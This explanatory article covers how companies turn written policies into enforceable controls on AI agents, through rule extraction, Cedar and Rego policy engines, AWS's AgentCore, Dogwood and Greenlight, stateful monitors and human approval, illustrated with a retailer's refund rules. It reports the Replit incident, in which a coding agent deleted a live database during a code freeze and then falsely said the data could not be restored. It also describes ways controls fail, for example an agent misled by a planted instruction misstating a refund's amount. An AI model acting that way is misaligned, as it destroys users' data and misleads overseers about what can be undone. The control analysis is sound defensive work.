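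Only 45 of the 385 rules (12%) can be tested from the system's inputs and outputs alone. Testing the others requires logs, configuration files, code repositories or a signed statement. Far more rules are therefore testable than a gateway could enforce. For example, an auditor can check whether a company has documented its risk assessment, but if the company hasn't, there is no tool call for a gateway to block.

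Datla and colleagues write that the extracted rules "closely match strong human baselines". Their detailed results support this better for finding passages that contain rules than for extracting their content. Human annotators had marked these passages and filled in the fields of each rule by hand. The pipeline produced at least one rule for 71% to 76% of the marked passages in three of the documents, and for 55% in the AI Act. Its average scores for the content of the fields were between 0.24 and 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. Passages that the pipeline missed probably count as zero in those averages. If so, the scores on the passages it found would still be only about 0.34 to 0.44.

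The measure may be somewhat harsh, because another language model scored most of the fields and may have marked down entries that meant the same thing in different words. The human annotators also didn't fully agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to.

Still, a rule with the wrong condition is of little use, and conditions, such as the $100 in rule 1, seem to be a weak point. In a separate comparison of two small OpenAI models, the best set-up scored 0.66 on actors, 0.56 on requirements and 0.43 on conditions. In that set-up, a second model criticised each rule and a third repaired it. These steps helped the better of the two extraction models but lowered the weaker one's score on requirements from 0.40 to 0.27.

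Datla and colleagues also list recurring errors. The pipeline drops qualifiers, fails to track nested exceptions, and blurs the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". Its removal of duplicates can also be questionable. For example, it merged two duties from Article 10 of the AI Act, one to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and one to make sure that the processing records explain why. The researchers consider these a single obligation, but a company could do the first and forget the second.

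The case for using such a pipeline anyway is that it is cheap and fast. Processing the four documents took about $20 of model use and at most three hours each. At five to eight minutes per rule, experienced annotators would need between 32 and 51 hours for the same 385 rules. That comparison excludes the time people would need to correct the pipeline's output, which could be considerable at these accuracy levels.

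A small trial suggests that extracted rules can be useful once someone has picked good ones. The researchers turned three HIPAA rules into output checks for an assistant and sent it 60 prompts, most of which disguised a forbidden request or built it up from parts. The share of responses that broke a rule, as judged by a model, fell from 34% to 5%. But all three rules can be tested from inputs and outputs, so the trial provides little evidence about the 88% of rules that can't.

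### Compiling a policy into a prompt

Some teams skip the formal language and turn the policy into instructions for a judge model. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, did this for two internal applications at the data-storage company Pure Storage, one for human resources and one for security operations. Their system reads design documents, sorts the rules it finds into acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs, and attaches any examples from the documents. The result becomes a prompt for a small model, which classifies each message as allowed or not and gives a one-sentence reason. Before deployment, security engineers approve the prompt, reject it or ask for changes.

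A prompt can include rules that no policy engine could apply, such as rule 4, and staff who cannot program can read it. However, a model judges whether the rules have been followed, with none of the guarantees of code.

Extraction was again the weak part. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the requirements that security engineers had identified for the human-resources application and 19.4% for security operations. The other three models found fewer than a fifth for either application. All four models are old, and current ones would probably do better. In a separate test with 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, GPT-4o applied the finished prompts correctly between 68% and 73% of the time. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this good enough for a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people. They don't report how the errors divide between false blocks and missed violations,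 which the retailer would need to know before using such a prompt.

The engineers asked for minor changes to both prompts and then deployed them. This kind of review is good at catching badly worded rules but much worse at catching missing ones, because a reviewer who reads only the draft has nothing to compare it with.

### Writing rules in plain English

Another approach is to have people write simpler English. AWS has offered a commercial version since March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A user types a sentence, and a language model converts it to Cedar. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a sentence letting a user called "refund-agent" pay refunds below $500 becomes a permission with one condition on the user's name and one on the amount.

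The manual tells users to state who may do what, and when. It warns against subjective words such as "reasonable" and ambiguous phrases such as "A or B and C". A missing condition is harder to notice. "Allow users with scope admin:write to update coverage" is clear and translates into valid code. But if the author meant it to apply only to active insurance policies, the code allows too much, and the translator could not tell that from the sentence.

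In August 2026 AWS extended the service to whole documents. It now splits the text into single rules and sets aside those it cannot express before it tries to translate the rest. The order matters because a model that has to translate everything may turn an inexpressible rule into valid code for some other rule. AWS gives four reasons for setting a rule aside:

| Reason | AWS's example, shortened |
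|---|---|
| It puts no condition on any particular action | Act in the customer's best financial interest |
| It asks for a change, and an engine can only allow or deny | Remove Social Security numbers from notes |
| The language lacks the concept | No wire transfers on bank holidays |
| It reaches beyond one session | Ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions |

The retailer's rule 3 would fail for the last reason, since a month of refunds to one customer covers many chats.

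### What formal checks can find

Cedar leaves out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, so software can convert a set of Cedar rules into a mathematical formula. A solver can then use the formula to search all possible requests, which ordinary testing cannot do. If it finds that no request is allowed, the rules block everything, and if it finds that none is denied, they allow everything. To compare an old version of the rules with a new one, the solver looks for a request that one allows and the other denies.

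AWS gives examples of the errors this finds. One rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer can have both tiers, so the rule never applies; it should have said "or". Another rule allows a discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it always applies. In a third example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but a prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, so the first rule never has any effect.

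Comparing versions may be the most useful check for a reviewer. In AWS's example, somebody adds a quantity condition to an exception that excludes limited-edition products from a discount. The condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, although the added condition looks like a tightening.

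A simpler check compares the names in a rule with the list of tools. In AWS's *Policy create and update*, a rule that mentions a tool called "nonExistentTool" fails. By default, the service refuses a rule if the analysis finds any problem, but a setting allows the rule to be accepted anyway.

In AWS's service, a model translates the policy into Cedar code and tries again when these checks find errors. AWS says this "significantly improves" accuracy but gives no figures.

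All of these checks compare the code with itself or with a list of tools, not with what the author meant. Suppose the retailer's developer writes the refund limit as 100, but the payment system uses cents and the limit should be 10,000. The rule still names a real function and a real field, contradicts nothing, and blocks some refunds while allowing others, so a solver would not flag the error.

Logical analysis isn't available for the Dogwood version of rule 1, which depends on an earlier approval. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't work with conditions on earlier events, so a set of rules that uses such conditions can't be analysed this way. The retailer could keep the analysis by having ordinary program code look up the approval and pass the engine a yes or no, but the analysis wouldn't cover that code, which would contain the difficult part of the rule.

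### Wider coverage or excessive blocking

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tested a full translation from text to Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy. Cedar's tools then checked the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they matched the text. Gemini 3 Pro then tried again, using the feedback from both checks.

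Mondl and colleagues used the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. It has 88 candidate requirements, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had enforced with hand-written checks. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from that study through their own Cedar rules. The most interesting runs are those the hand-written checks had already guarded, because they contained no violations of the 23 requirements.

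| Runs already guarded by hand-written checks | Blocked by the Cedar rules | Blocked, among runs that tried to write data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 167 of 300 (56%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |
| Hostile users | 42 of 49 (86%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written checks do. They could be right, since a run can satisfy 23 requirements and break others. But rules that are too strict would also produce a high block rate, and they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job.

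The table suggests that the rules block too much. They stopped 99% of the ordinary runs that tried to write data and 100% of the hostile ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They also stopped 82 ordinary runs that never tried to write anything, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' statement that their rules cannot block such runs.

The appendix lists the rules, which helps explain why they fire so often. The two most active, with 416 denials each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any write, as the policy specifies. If the recorded runs contain no such exchange, the rules will block every write regardless of its content. A live agent might respond to the block by asking for confirmation and then finish the task, but a replay of old runs cannot show this.

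Other rules go beyond the policy or distort it:

- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The code forbids requests for more than 50 records, a number that the policy doesn't contain. According to a comment in the code, legitimate requests rarely exceed 10 records, yet this rule fired 139 times.
- The policy forbids marking an order "stat", meaning urgent, unless the user asked for that. One rule enforces this. Another forbids any order whose priority is something other than "stat", and it fired 280 times. If the user hasn't asked for urgency, the agent can therefore only get an order through by leaving the priority out.
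- After a tool error, the policy tells the agent to stop, report the failure and suggest safe next steps. The code blocks any tool call that directly follows an error, which also prevents the agent from correcting a mistyped request. Hong and colleagues' checks return an error whenever they block a call, so an agent that corrected itself as they intended may have set off this rule.

The rule about "stat" orders comes from the program code of Hong and colleagues' medical server, not from the policy. It is one of 20 prohibitions, out of 39 in the appendix, that copy restrictions from that code. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe these restrictions to make the comparison fair, and they labelled them clearly. The other 19 prohibitions come from the policy text, but the researchers don't report how many of the 88 requirements these cover.

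Formal analysis is also of limited help here, because 13 of the 39 rules rely on values that separate program code works out from earlier events in the run. One of them blocks prescriptions until the user has confirmed an allergy check. The program code checks for this by searching the user's messages for a pattern built from words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". The Cedar part of the rule reads only the resulting yes or no, so Cedar's tools cannot check whether the pattern is a sensible test.

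The block rate is weak evidence of wider coverage and fairly strong evidence of excessive blocking. Better evidence would come from people reading a sample of the blocked runs and deciding whether each one broke the written policy. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protections off entirely.

### When text and code agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a precise standard for a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. The written text N and the formal policy P must agree on what the agent may do in every state that the deployment can reach:

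For every action *a* in every reachable state *s*: N permits *a* in *s* if and only if P permits *a* in *s*.

The "if and only if" condition rules out both missed violations, where P permits what N forbids, and false blocks, where P forbids what N permits. Mondl and colleagues' block rate counts what P forbids but doesn't show whether N forbids it too, so it can't separate correct blocks from false ones.

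Nobody can check mutual entailment directly, because the policy N is written in ordinary language and may have more than one meaning. Any automated procedure that decides what N permits will sometimes be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore describes three open problems whose solutions would bring translations closer to mutual entailment.

The first is grounding, or fixing what the words refer to. For rule 1, somebody has to decide whether store credit is a refund and whether a shift supervisor is a manager. Until then, it makes no sense to ask whether the code is correct. The second is whether restricting the text or the code could make an automated comparison reliable enough to be useful. AWS's advice to state who, what and when is a modest step in this direction. The third is to build translators that can update the code as the text changes, with a limit on how far the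 code can differ from the text. None of the systems above offers such a limit.

### The review that remains

For now, a person has to compare the code with the policy. AWS's service makes this easier by returning each generated rule next to the sentence it came from, but AWS states that validation doesn't confirm that a rule matches the author's meaning. The generated rules are only candidates, and according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes them after seven days unless someone turns them into policies.

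Reading the two versions side by side is a good start, but few policy owners can read code well enough to notice what is missing. Test cases are probably a better use of their time. The managers describe some situations and write down the right answer for each, ideally before anyone shows them the code. A developer then runs the cases. For rule 1 and the code above, the results would look like this:

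| Refund | What the managers want | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| $100 exactly, no approval | Allow | Allows |
| $140, no approval | Block | Blocks |
| $140, approved ten minutes ago | Allow | Allows |
| $140, approved for a different order | Block | Blocks |
| $140 as two payments of $70, no approval | Block the second | Allows both |
| $140 paid twice on one approval | Block the second | Allows both |
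| $140 charged by mistake, no approval | Allow | Blocks |

The code gives the wrong answer in the last three cases. The split payment requires the additional rule about an order's total. The double payment requires an approval that works only once, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a pattern for that. For the mistaken charge, the managers have to add an exception to the policy before the developer adds one to the code. AWS has begun to use such cases in a related product that checks AI responses against a formal policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how customers' plain-language tests help refine that policy.

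Running the cases matters because even careful readers can misunderstand the language. AWS's article on Dogwood explains that a limit on "request" events counts every attempt, including refunds that the engine denied. AWS's manual says that the system records a "request" event only for authorised requests and logs denied ones as errors. If the retailer uses such a limit to stop an agent that keeps trying forbidden refunds, it would work under the article's description but not under the manual's. A reviewer couldn't find out which is right by comparing the line of code with the English sentence, but a test with four denied refunds would show it.

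Someone also has to review the rules that the translator set aside. Each needs either another control, such as a check inside the payment system for rule 3, or a decision by the rule's owner to leave enforcement to people.

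## How a policy engine decides on an agent's action

Once a rule is in code, a policy engine applies it to every tool call that reaches the enforcement point. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes this process for a refund, and the steps would be much the same for the retailer's $140 refund for a broken blender.

### One refund through the gateway

The agent connects to the gateway with a login token, a signed record from an identity service. The token contains claims about its holder, such as a name and a role, and the signature stops the model from altering them.

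The agent then sends its tool call. The gateway intercepts the call before the refund function runs, and combines it with the token to build a request with four parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the blender example | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | The customer-service agent | The login token |
| Action | What they want to do | Issue a refund | The name of the tool |
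| Resource | What they want to do it to | The retailer's refund gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Other facts the rules may need | The order number and 14,000 cents | The arguments of the call |

The policy engine compares the request with its rules. The gateway passes the call to the payment system only if the engine allows it, and the gateway logs the decision either way.

The retailer has to decide whom the token identifies. If every chat uses the same token for the agent, the engine has no reliable record of which customer is in the chat, so it can't stop the agent from looking up one customer's orders while talking to another. A separate token for each customer's session would solve this.

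The rules can also take effect before the agent tries to use a tool. When an agent requests a list of tools from AWS's gateway, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would deny regardless of its arguments. AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool that hasn't been described to it. The refund tool would stay on the list, because the rules deny only some refunds.

### Cedar's decision procedure

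Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. A rule matches a request if the principal, action, resource and any conditions all fit. The engine then decides as follows:

1. If any forbid rule matches, deny the request.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, allow it.
3. If no rule matches, deny it.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and one matching forbid outweighs any number of permits. The retailer's rule 1 needs one rule of each type:

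```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"customer-service",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when   { context.input.amount > 10000 }
unless { context.manager_approved };
```

The permit policy lets the customer-service agent issue refunds. The forbid policy stops any refund above 10,000 cents unless a manager has approved it. The retailer's own software, not the model, must look up the approval for this order and amount and add the result to the context. This version suits a gateway that the retailer builds around Cedar's open-source engine. AWS describes AgentCore's context as made up of the tool's arguments, so there the retailer would use the Dogwood version of rule 1 instead.

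| Refund | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60, no approval | Yes | No | Allow |
| $140, no approval | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| $140, approved | Yes | No | Allow |

If the agent tries to delete an order, the engine denies the request because no permit covers it, even if nobody thought of that action when writing the policy.

Missing information can defeat this arrangement. Suppose a software update stops adding the approval field to the context. For a $140 refund, the forbid then asks for a value that doesn't exist and produces an error. Cedar skips rules that produce errors, so only the permit remains and the engine allows the refund. The retailer can avoid this by putting the limit in the permit and dropping the forbid:

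```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"customer-service",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 10000 || context.manager_approved };
```

This gives the same three decisions, but if the approval field is missing, Cedar skips the permit and denies the $140 refund. Cedar's validator can also catch the problem before deployment if the developer has declared the field as optional.

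### Cedar compared with Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that many companies already use for other software, such as cloud infrastructure. Its rules are in a language called Rego, which gives authors more freedom than Cedar. In Rego, rule 1 might look like this:

```
package retailer

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool_name == "issue_refund"
  input.amount <= 10000
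}

allow if {
  input.tool_name == "issue_refund"
  input.manager_approved == true
}
```

Each "allow" block is a separate way to get permission, and every line in a block must be true. If the approval field is missing, the second block fails and the default applies, so the engine denies a $140 refund.

Rego can count items, work through lists and match complex text patterns. Cedar has no loops, and its only text matching is a simple wildcard. A Rego policy can also return more than a yes or no, such as a reason for the decision or a note that a manager must approve the action.

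The disadvantage of Rego is that it has no built-in rule that a prohibition overrides a permission. Policy authors have to write this rule themselves, and it is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, a tutorial for developers, contains two examples of this. One sample policy allows web searches and has a "deny" block for very long requests from anyone but administrators. But by default the software queries OPA only for the value of "allow", so the "deny" block has no effect and a very long web search is allowed.

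According to a comment in the other sample, file deletion is blocked "unconditionally". The code below it allows every agent to use any tool not named "file_delete", including tools that run code. A separate rule lets administrators delete files. In Cedar, a forbid policy on file deletion would apply to administrators too.

Cedar is also easier to analyse than Rego. Rego's extra features make it much harder for a solver to search every possible request, so people who write Rego policies mostly rely on test cases.

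Cedar also appears to be faster than OPA. *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization* (Cutler et al., 2024), written by Cedar's developers, reports that it is roughly 40 to 80 times as fast. This probably matters little for agents, because the model usually takes seconds to respond. The way a team runs OPA can matter more. Microsoft says starting a new OPA process for each decision takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and recommends keeping a server running where delays matter.

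Either language would work for the retailer's rule 1. Cedar seems the safer choice for a team with little experience writing policies. Rego makes more sense for a company that already has OPA and people who know it.

### Two ways to deploy an engine

AWS built Cedar into a gateway service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview on 2 December 2025, and the service became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026. An administrator sets the engine to enforce its decisions or only log them.

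The service's rules can now also use signals from elsewhere, such as a score for how likely a message is to be an attack. AWS describes the enforcement as deterministic, and the engine does always give the same request the same decision, but the score comes from a classifier that can be wrong.

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026. It is a library that developers add to the agent's own program. It has its own simple rule format and can also call OPA and Cedar. This makes it easy to adopt, but each team has to install it correctly in each agent. An agent that can change files or run code on the same machine may be able to tamper with the library, which is much harder to do with a separate gateway.

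The toolkit checks its own rules first, from highest to lowest priority, and stops at the first match. If none matches, it checks OPA and Cedar, in the order the developer registered them, and then falls back to a default. So if one of the toolkit's own rules allows all refunds, the toolkit never evaluates a Cedar rule that forbids large ones. Cedar's guarantee that forbid rules override permit rules therefore holds only among the Cedar rules.

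If the toolkit can't find OPA's command-line program on the machine, it switches to a small built-in evaluator that handles only common Rego patterns. Microsoft's list of supported patterns includes "equal" and "not equal" but not "greater than" or "less than", which rule 1 needs. The retailer should therefore test its rules on the same set-up it uses for real customers.

### What AWS Greenlight adds

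AWS opened a preview of another service, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026. In its press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS promises that mathematical proof will keep agents within set boundaries at all times. Part of the motivation is that small error rates add up. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The figure is 37% if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But an engine can prevent only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop the agent from refunding $60 for the wrong item.

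Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight prepares and checks rules, then deploys them either to AgentCore's existing gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Much of what Greenlight does was already available in some form.

| Function | AgentCore Policy | Greenlight |
|---|---|---|
| Block calls outside the agent's own code | Yes | Yes, through the gateway or the sandbox |
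| Draft rules with a language model | From sentences and policy documents | Also from runbooks, business data and logs of past tool calls |
| Find conflicting rules | Yes | Yes |
| Deny by default | Tools behind the gateway | Tools and network destinations |
| Show what a new rule would block | By running it in log-only mode | Also beforehand, using recorded calls |
| Search sequences of calls for a way around the rules | Not with Cedar's analysis | Yes |

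The search through sequences looks like the most important addition. Permission to read the finance folder and permission to send email may each be reasonable, but an agent with both could break the retailer's rule 5. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Millward (2026) describes a search for such combinations of access.

Dogwood already gave AgentCore rules that depend on earlier events, although Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), also counts such rules as an advance. The advance would be analysing them before they take effect, which Cedar's own tools can't do.

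The proofs rest on assumptions, which Dickson credits AWS's documentation with listing. They hold only if tools report accurately, so a proof doesn't apply if an identity check wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. Some checks end without an answer. A check on an agent's permissions covers only the gateway the customer names, so it can't rule out access to another one.

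These limits make "always" in the press release too strong. No customers have reported results yet. Delta Air Lines, for example, is still planning to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow airline policy.

### Where the engine gives the wrong answer

An engine can apply a correct rule and still reach the wrong decision if the facts in the request are false. How much this matters depends on how the false fact is used. If the model understates the amount of a refund, the payment system pays the smaller amount. But in AWS's rule that excludes limited-edition products from a bulk discount, the model supplies the list of product types. If it leaves "limited edition" off the list, the engine allows the discount. AWS says the engine will reject unexpected arguments, but this list would look normal. The retailer should let the model supply only values that determine what the tool does, such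 as the amount, and look up everything else in its own records.

Some tools are too general for any rule to work well. The engine can read the amount in a call to the refund function. But if the agent also has a password for the payment system and a tool that sends arbitrary web requests, it can issue the same refund without calling that function. A rule that searches requests for the word "refund" could miss this one, because the address might contain only a code number. Command lines are even harder to check, because the engine may receive only the name of a script. It is better to remove the general tool or the password, or to limit which addresses the agent can reach.

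An engine can also be unavailable. A gateway "fails closed" if it blocks calls when it gets no decision, and "fails open" if it lets them through. In Microsoft's toolkit, a timeout or an invalid policy doesn't stop the program. The toolkit returns a decision with an error message, which the developer's code has to check for. The tutorial shows how to print whether that decision is allow or deny, but doesn't specify which it will be. The retailer should fail closed for refunds, since a customer can wait an hour for money, but it might reasonably let the agent keep answering questions about delivery times.

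Denying by default helps with maintenance as well as with unforeseen actions, because rules can become out of date. Suppose a developer replaces the refund function with one called "pay_customer" and forgets to update the policy. If the retailer permits only named actions, the engine blocks every refund and somebody notices within minutes. But a Cedar sample in Microsoft's tutorial ends by permitting anything not explicitly forbidden. Under a rule like that, the new function would pay refunds of any size without anything appearing to be broken.

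### A prohibition without a control

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. He had announced a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that erased records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

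Most of these details come from Lemkin's public posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent had access to the live database, and nothing outside the model checked whether a freeze was in force. Lemkin complained at the time that Replit gave him no way to enforce one.

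A policy engine might have helped, but only if the agent had changed the database through narrow functions such as "delete_records". If it could run any database command, a rule would have had to recognise every command that destroys data. Replit's simpler and probably better response was to start separating development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an application would not have access to the live data.

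### Approval by a person

Cedar returns only allow or deny, but rule 1 needs a third outcome, in which the refund waits for a manager. The retailer can build this from the other two. After a denial, the agent or, preferably, the surrounding software sends the case to a manager. If the manager approves, the software records the decision, the agent repeats the call, and the engine allows it because the approval is now on record.

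The manager needs enough information to disagree with the agent. A message that reads "Customer's blender arrived broken, refund recommended" invites a yes. A useful approval screen would show:

- the exact call that will run, including the amount and the account that receives the money
- the order, the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds, taken from the retailer's own systems
- the customer's actual words and any photographs
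- the rule that sent the case to a manager

The approval screen should above all show the manager the exact call, because an agent that has read a planted instruction might describe a $900 refund as a $90 one, and a manager who sees only the description would approve it. The approval should apply only to that call. A manager also needs an easy way to refuse or ask a question, and enough time to do either.

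The usual worry about approval prompts is that people stop reading them. AWS calls this approval fatigue but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, so the prompts rarely changed what the agent did. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless, but people who almost always click "yes" are likely to miss the rare case where they shouldn't.

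Doctors have faced a similar problem for much longer. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were probably correct, since the software often warns about minor risks, but frequent unnecessary warnings give doctors less reason to read the next one carefully.

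Human review also takes time. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users think constant review defeats the purpose of automation, because agents spend their time waiting for people. If the retailer's managers get fifty cases a day and need three minutes for each, they spend two and a half hours a day on refunds. If most of those cases are obvious, the retailer would do better to raise the limit to $150 and have managers read the remaining cases properly.

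Approval is most valuable for actions that are rare, costly and hard to reverse. For Greenlight, Dickson similarly advises keeping a person involved in anything irreversible until the rules have earned trust.

### Exceptions and switched-off controls

Some exceptions come up often enough to belong in the rule. The customer whom the payment system charged twice for a blender should get $140 back without waiting for a manager. In Cedar, the developer can't achieve this by adding a permit for duplicate charges, because the forbid on large refunds would still win. The exception has to go into the forbid itself:

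```
unless { context.manager_approved || context.duplicate_charge };
```

As with the approval, the new fact has to come from the retailer's own systems. The restriction on where exceptions go is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from accidentally weakening a prohibition with a rule elsewhere. In Microsoft's own rule format, a developer can create an exception by adding an "allow" rule with a higher priority. This is quicker, but somebody reviewing the original prohibition can more easily overlook the exception.

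Other exceptions are temporary. If the retailer recalls a faulty $180 kettle, it may want the agent to refund every buyer without approval for the next month. AWS shows rules that compare dates with the system clock, so the exception can include an end date. Without one, the agent may still be making these refunds a year later. The exception should also name the product, and someone should be responsible for it.

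Mondl and colleagues warn that people look for a way to turn a control off when exceptions are slow to arrange. There is some evidence that users stop approving individual actions as they get used to an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have been replacing approval with supervision rather than giving up both. These figures cover permission prompts and don't show how often developers disable a policy engine.

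The complaint is still a good reason to test a rule for false blocks before enforcing it, either in trial mode or against recorded calls. The retailer can also reduce the temptation to turn rules off by giving developers a quick way to report a bad block and get the rule fixed. It should not let developers turn rules off themselves. A developer rushing to finish a release might turn off the refund limit for one test, and the limit may still be off when customers start using the new version.

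## Rules about sequences, totals and the flow of data

Suppose the retailer's agent gives a customer four $90 refunds over three weeks. Rule 1 allows each one without a manager because none exceeds $100. Together they come to $360, which breaks rule 3's limit of $300 a month.

A Cedar engine that looks at one request at a time can't prevent this. The fourth request differs from the first only in its order number, so the engine can't work out the total from it. Rule 2 has the same problem, because a request to change an address looks the same whether or not the agent has checked the customer's identity. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives two similar examples. In one, an agent places a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold. In the other, an agent looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number. Few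 of the benchmark requirements that Hong and colleagues examined needed a check on the order of actions or the flow of data, but rules 2 and 5 both do.

### Monitors with a memory

The remedy is a stateful monitor, a program that records relevant events and consults the record before each decision. For rule 2, the record can be very small:

```
                  identity check succeeds
  NOT VERIFIED  --------------------------->  VERIFIED
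  (block account                              (allow account
   changes)     <---------------------------   changes)
                         chat ends
```

Computer scientists call this an automaton, meaning a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The same rule can also be a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

□ ( change(a) → ( ¬end S verified(a) ) )

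Here □ means "always", → means "implies", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". Whenever the agent changes account *a*, the customer must have passed an identity check for account *a*, and the chat must not have ended since. If the rule did not specify the account, a customer who had passed the check for her own account could get the agent to change her husband's. The monitor therefore needs a separate automaton for each account.

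Rule 3 needs a running sum. If the retailer has paid a customer refunds of r₁, r₂, … at times t₁, t₂, …, the total at time t is

T(t) = the sum of all rᵢ for which t − 30 days < tᵢ ≤ t

and the monitor allows a new refund of x dollars only if T(t) + x ≤ 300.

| Refund | Paid in the past 30 days | Total with this refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $90 | $0 | $90 | Allow |
| Second $90 | $90 | $180 | Allow |
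| Third $90 | $180 | $270 | Allow |
| Fourth $90 | $270 | $360 | Block |

To enforce a refund limit over any 30-day period, the monitor has to keep the date and amount of every refund for 30 days. If the limit applies to a calendar month instead, the monitor needs only a running total for each customer, which it resets on the first. But a customer could then collect $300 on 31 May and another $300 the next day.

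The memory can be outside the policy engine. *Cedar Authorization*, from the manual for Strands Agents, a library for building agents, describes software that counts an agent's successful calls and gives Cedar the count as part of the context. An ordinary Cedar rule can then limit how many emails the agent sends. The retailer's payment system could supply a customer's 30-day total in the same way.

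A limit enforced outside the agent also makes the maximum loss predictable. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a rule that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. The business can work out the most it could pay in refunds without considering what a prompt injection might make the model do.

### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, its extension of Cedar, as open source in August 2026. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. Dogwood adds a "temporal" block, which can test whether an event happened within a time window or whether a condition has held since some event, and can compute a count or sum over recent events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the interpreter works out the result from the agent's history and adds it to the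 context before Cedar decides. Dogwood thus automates what the retailer could build itself with plain Cedar.

Rule 2 might look like this, adapted from AWS's example for bank transfers:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"change_account", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m Action::"verify_identity"::response{
    eventResource:   resource,
    input.account:   context.input.account,
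    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

This rule permits a change only if the identity tool returned "verified" for the same account in the past 15 minutes. The "eventResource" line restricts the search to events at the same gateway. The retailer also needs a plain permit for the identity tool, because without one the engine denies every identity check and records it as an error, so the condition is never true.

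The rule works only if no other permit covers account changes, because one matching permit is enough to allow an action. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a tutorial about an investment agent, gets this wrong. It writes all its controls as permits, and five of them apply to the tool that executes trades. One is supposed to require an adviser's approval for any trade above $25,000. Another permits a trade if the agent looked up a market price in the past 30 seconds. An agent that has just looked up a price can therefore make a $30,000 trade without approval.

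Two of the tutorial's rules are also wrong on their own. The cap on total trades adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of trades. The rule meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser does the reverse, because its permit applies only when there has been no contact. A few test cases would probably reveal both errors. Writing limits as forbids, as AWS's manual does in its budget example, would fix the separate problem of one permit overriding the limit in another.

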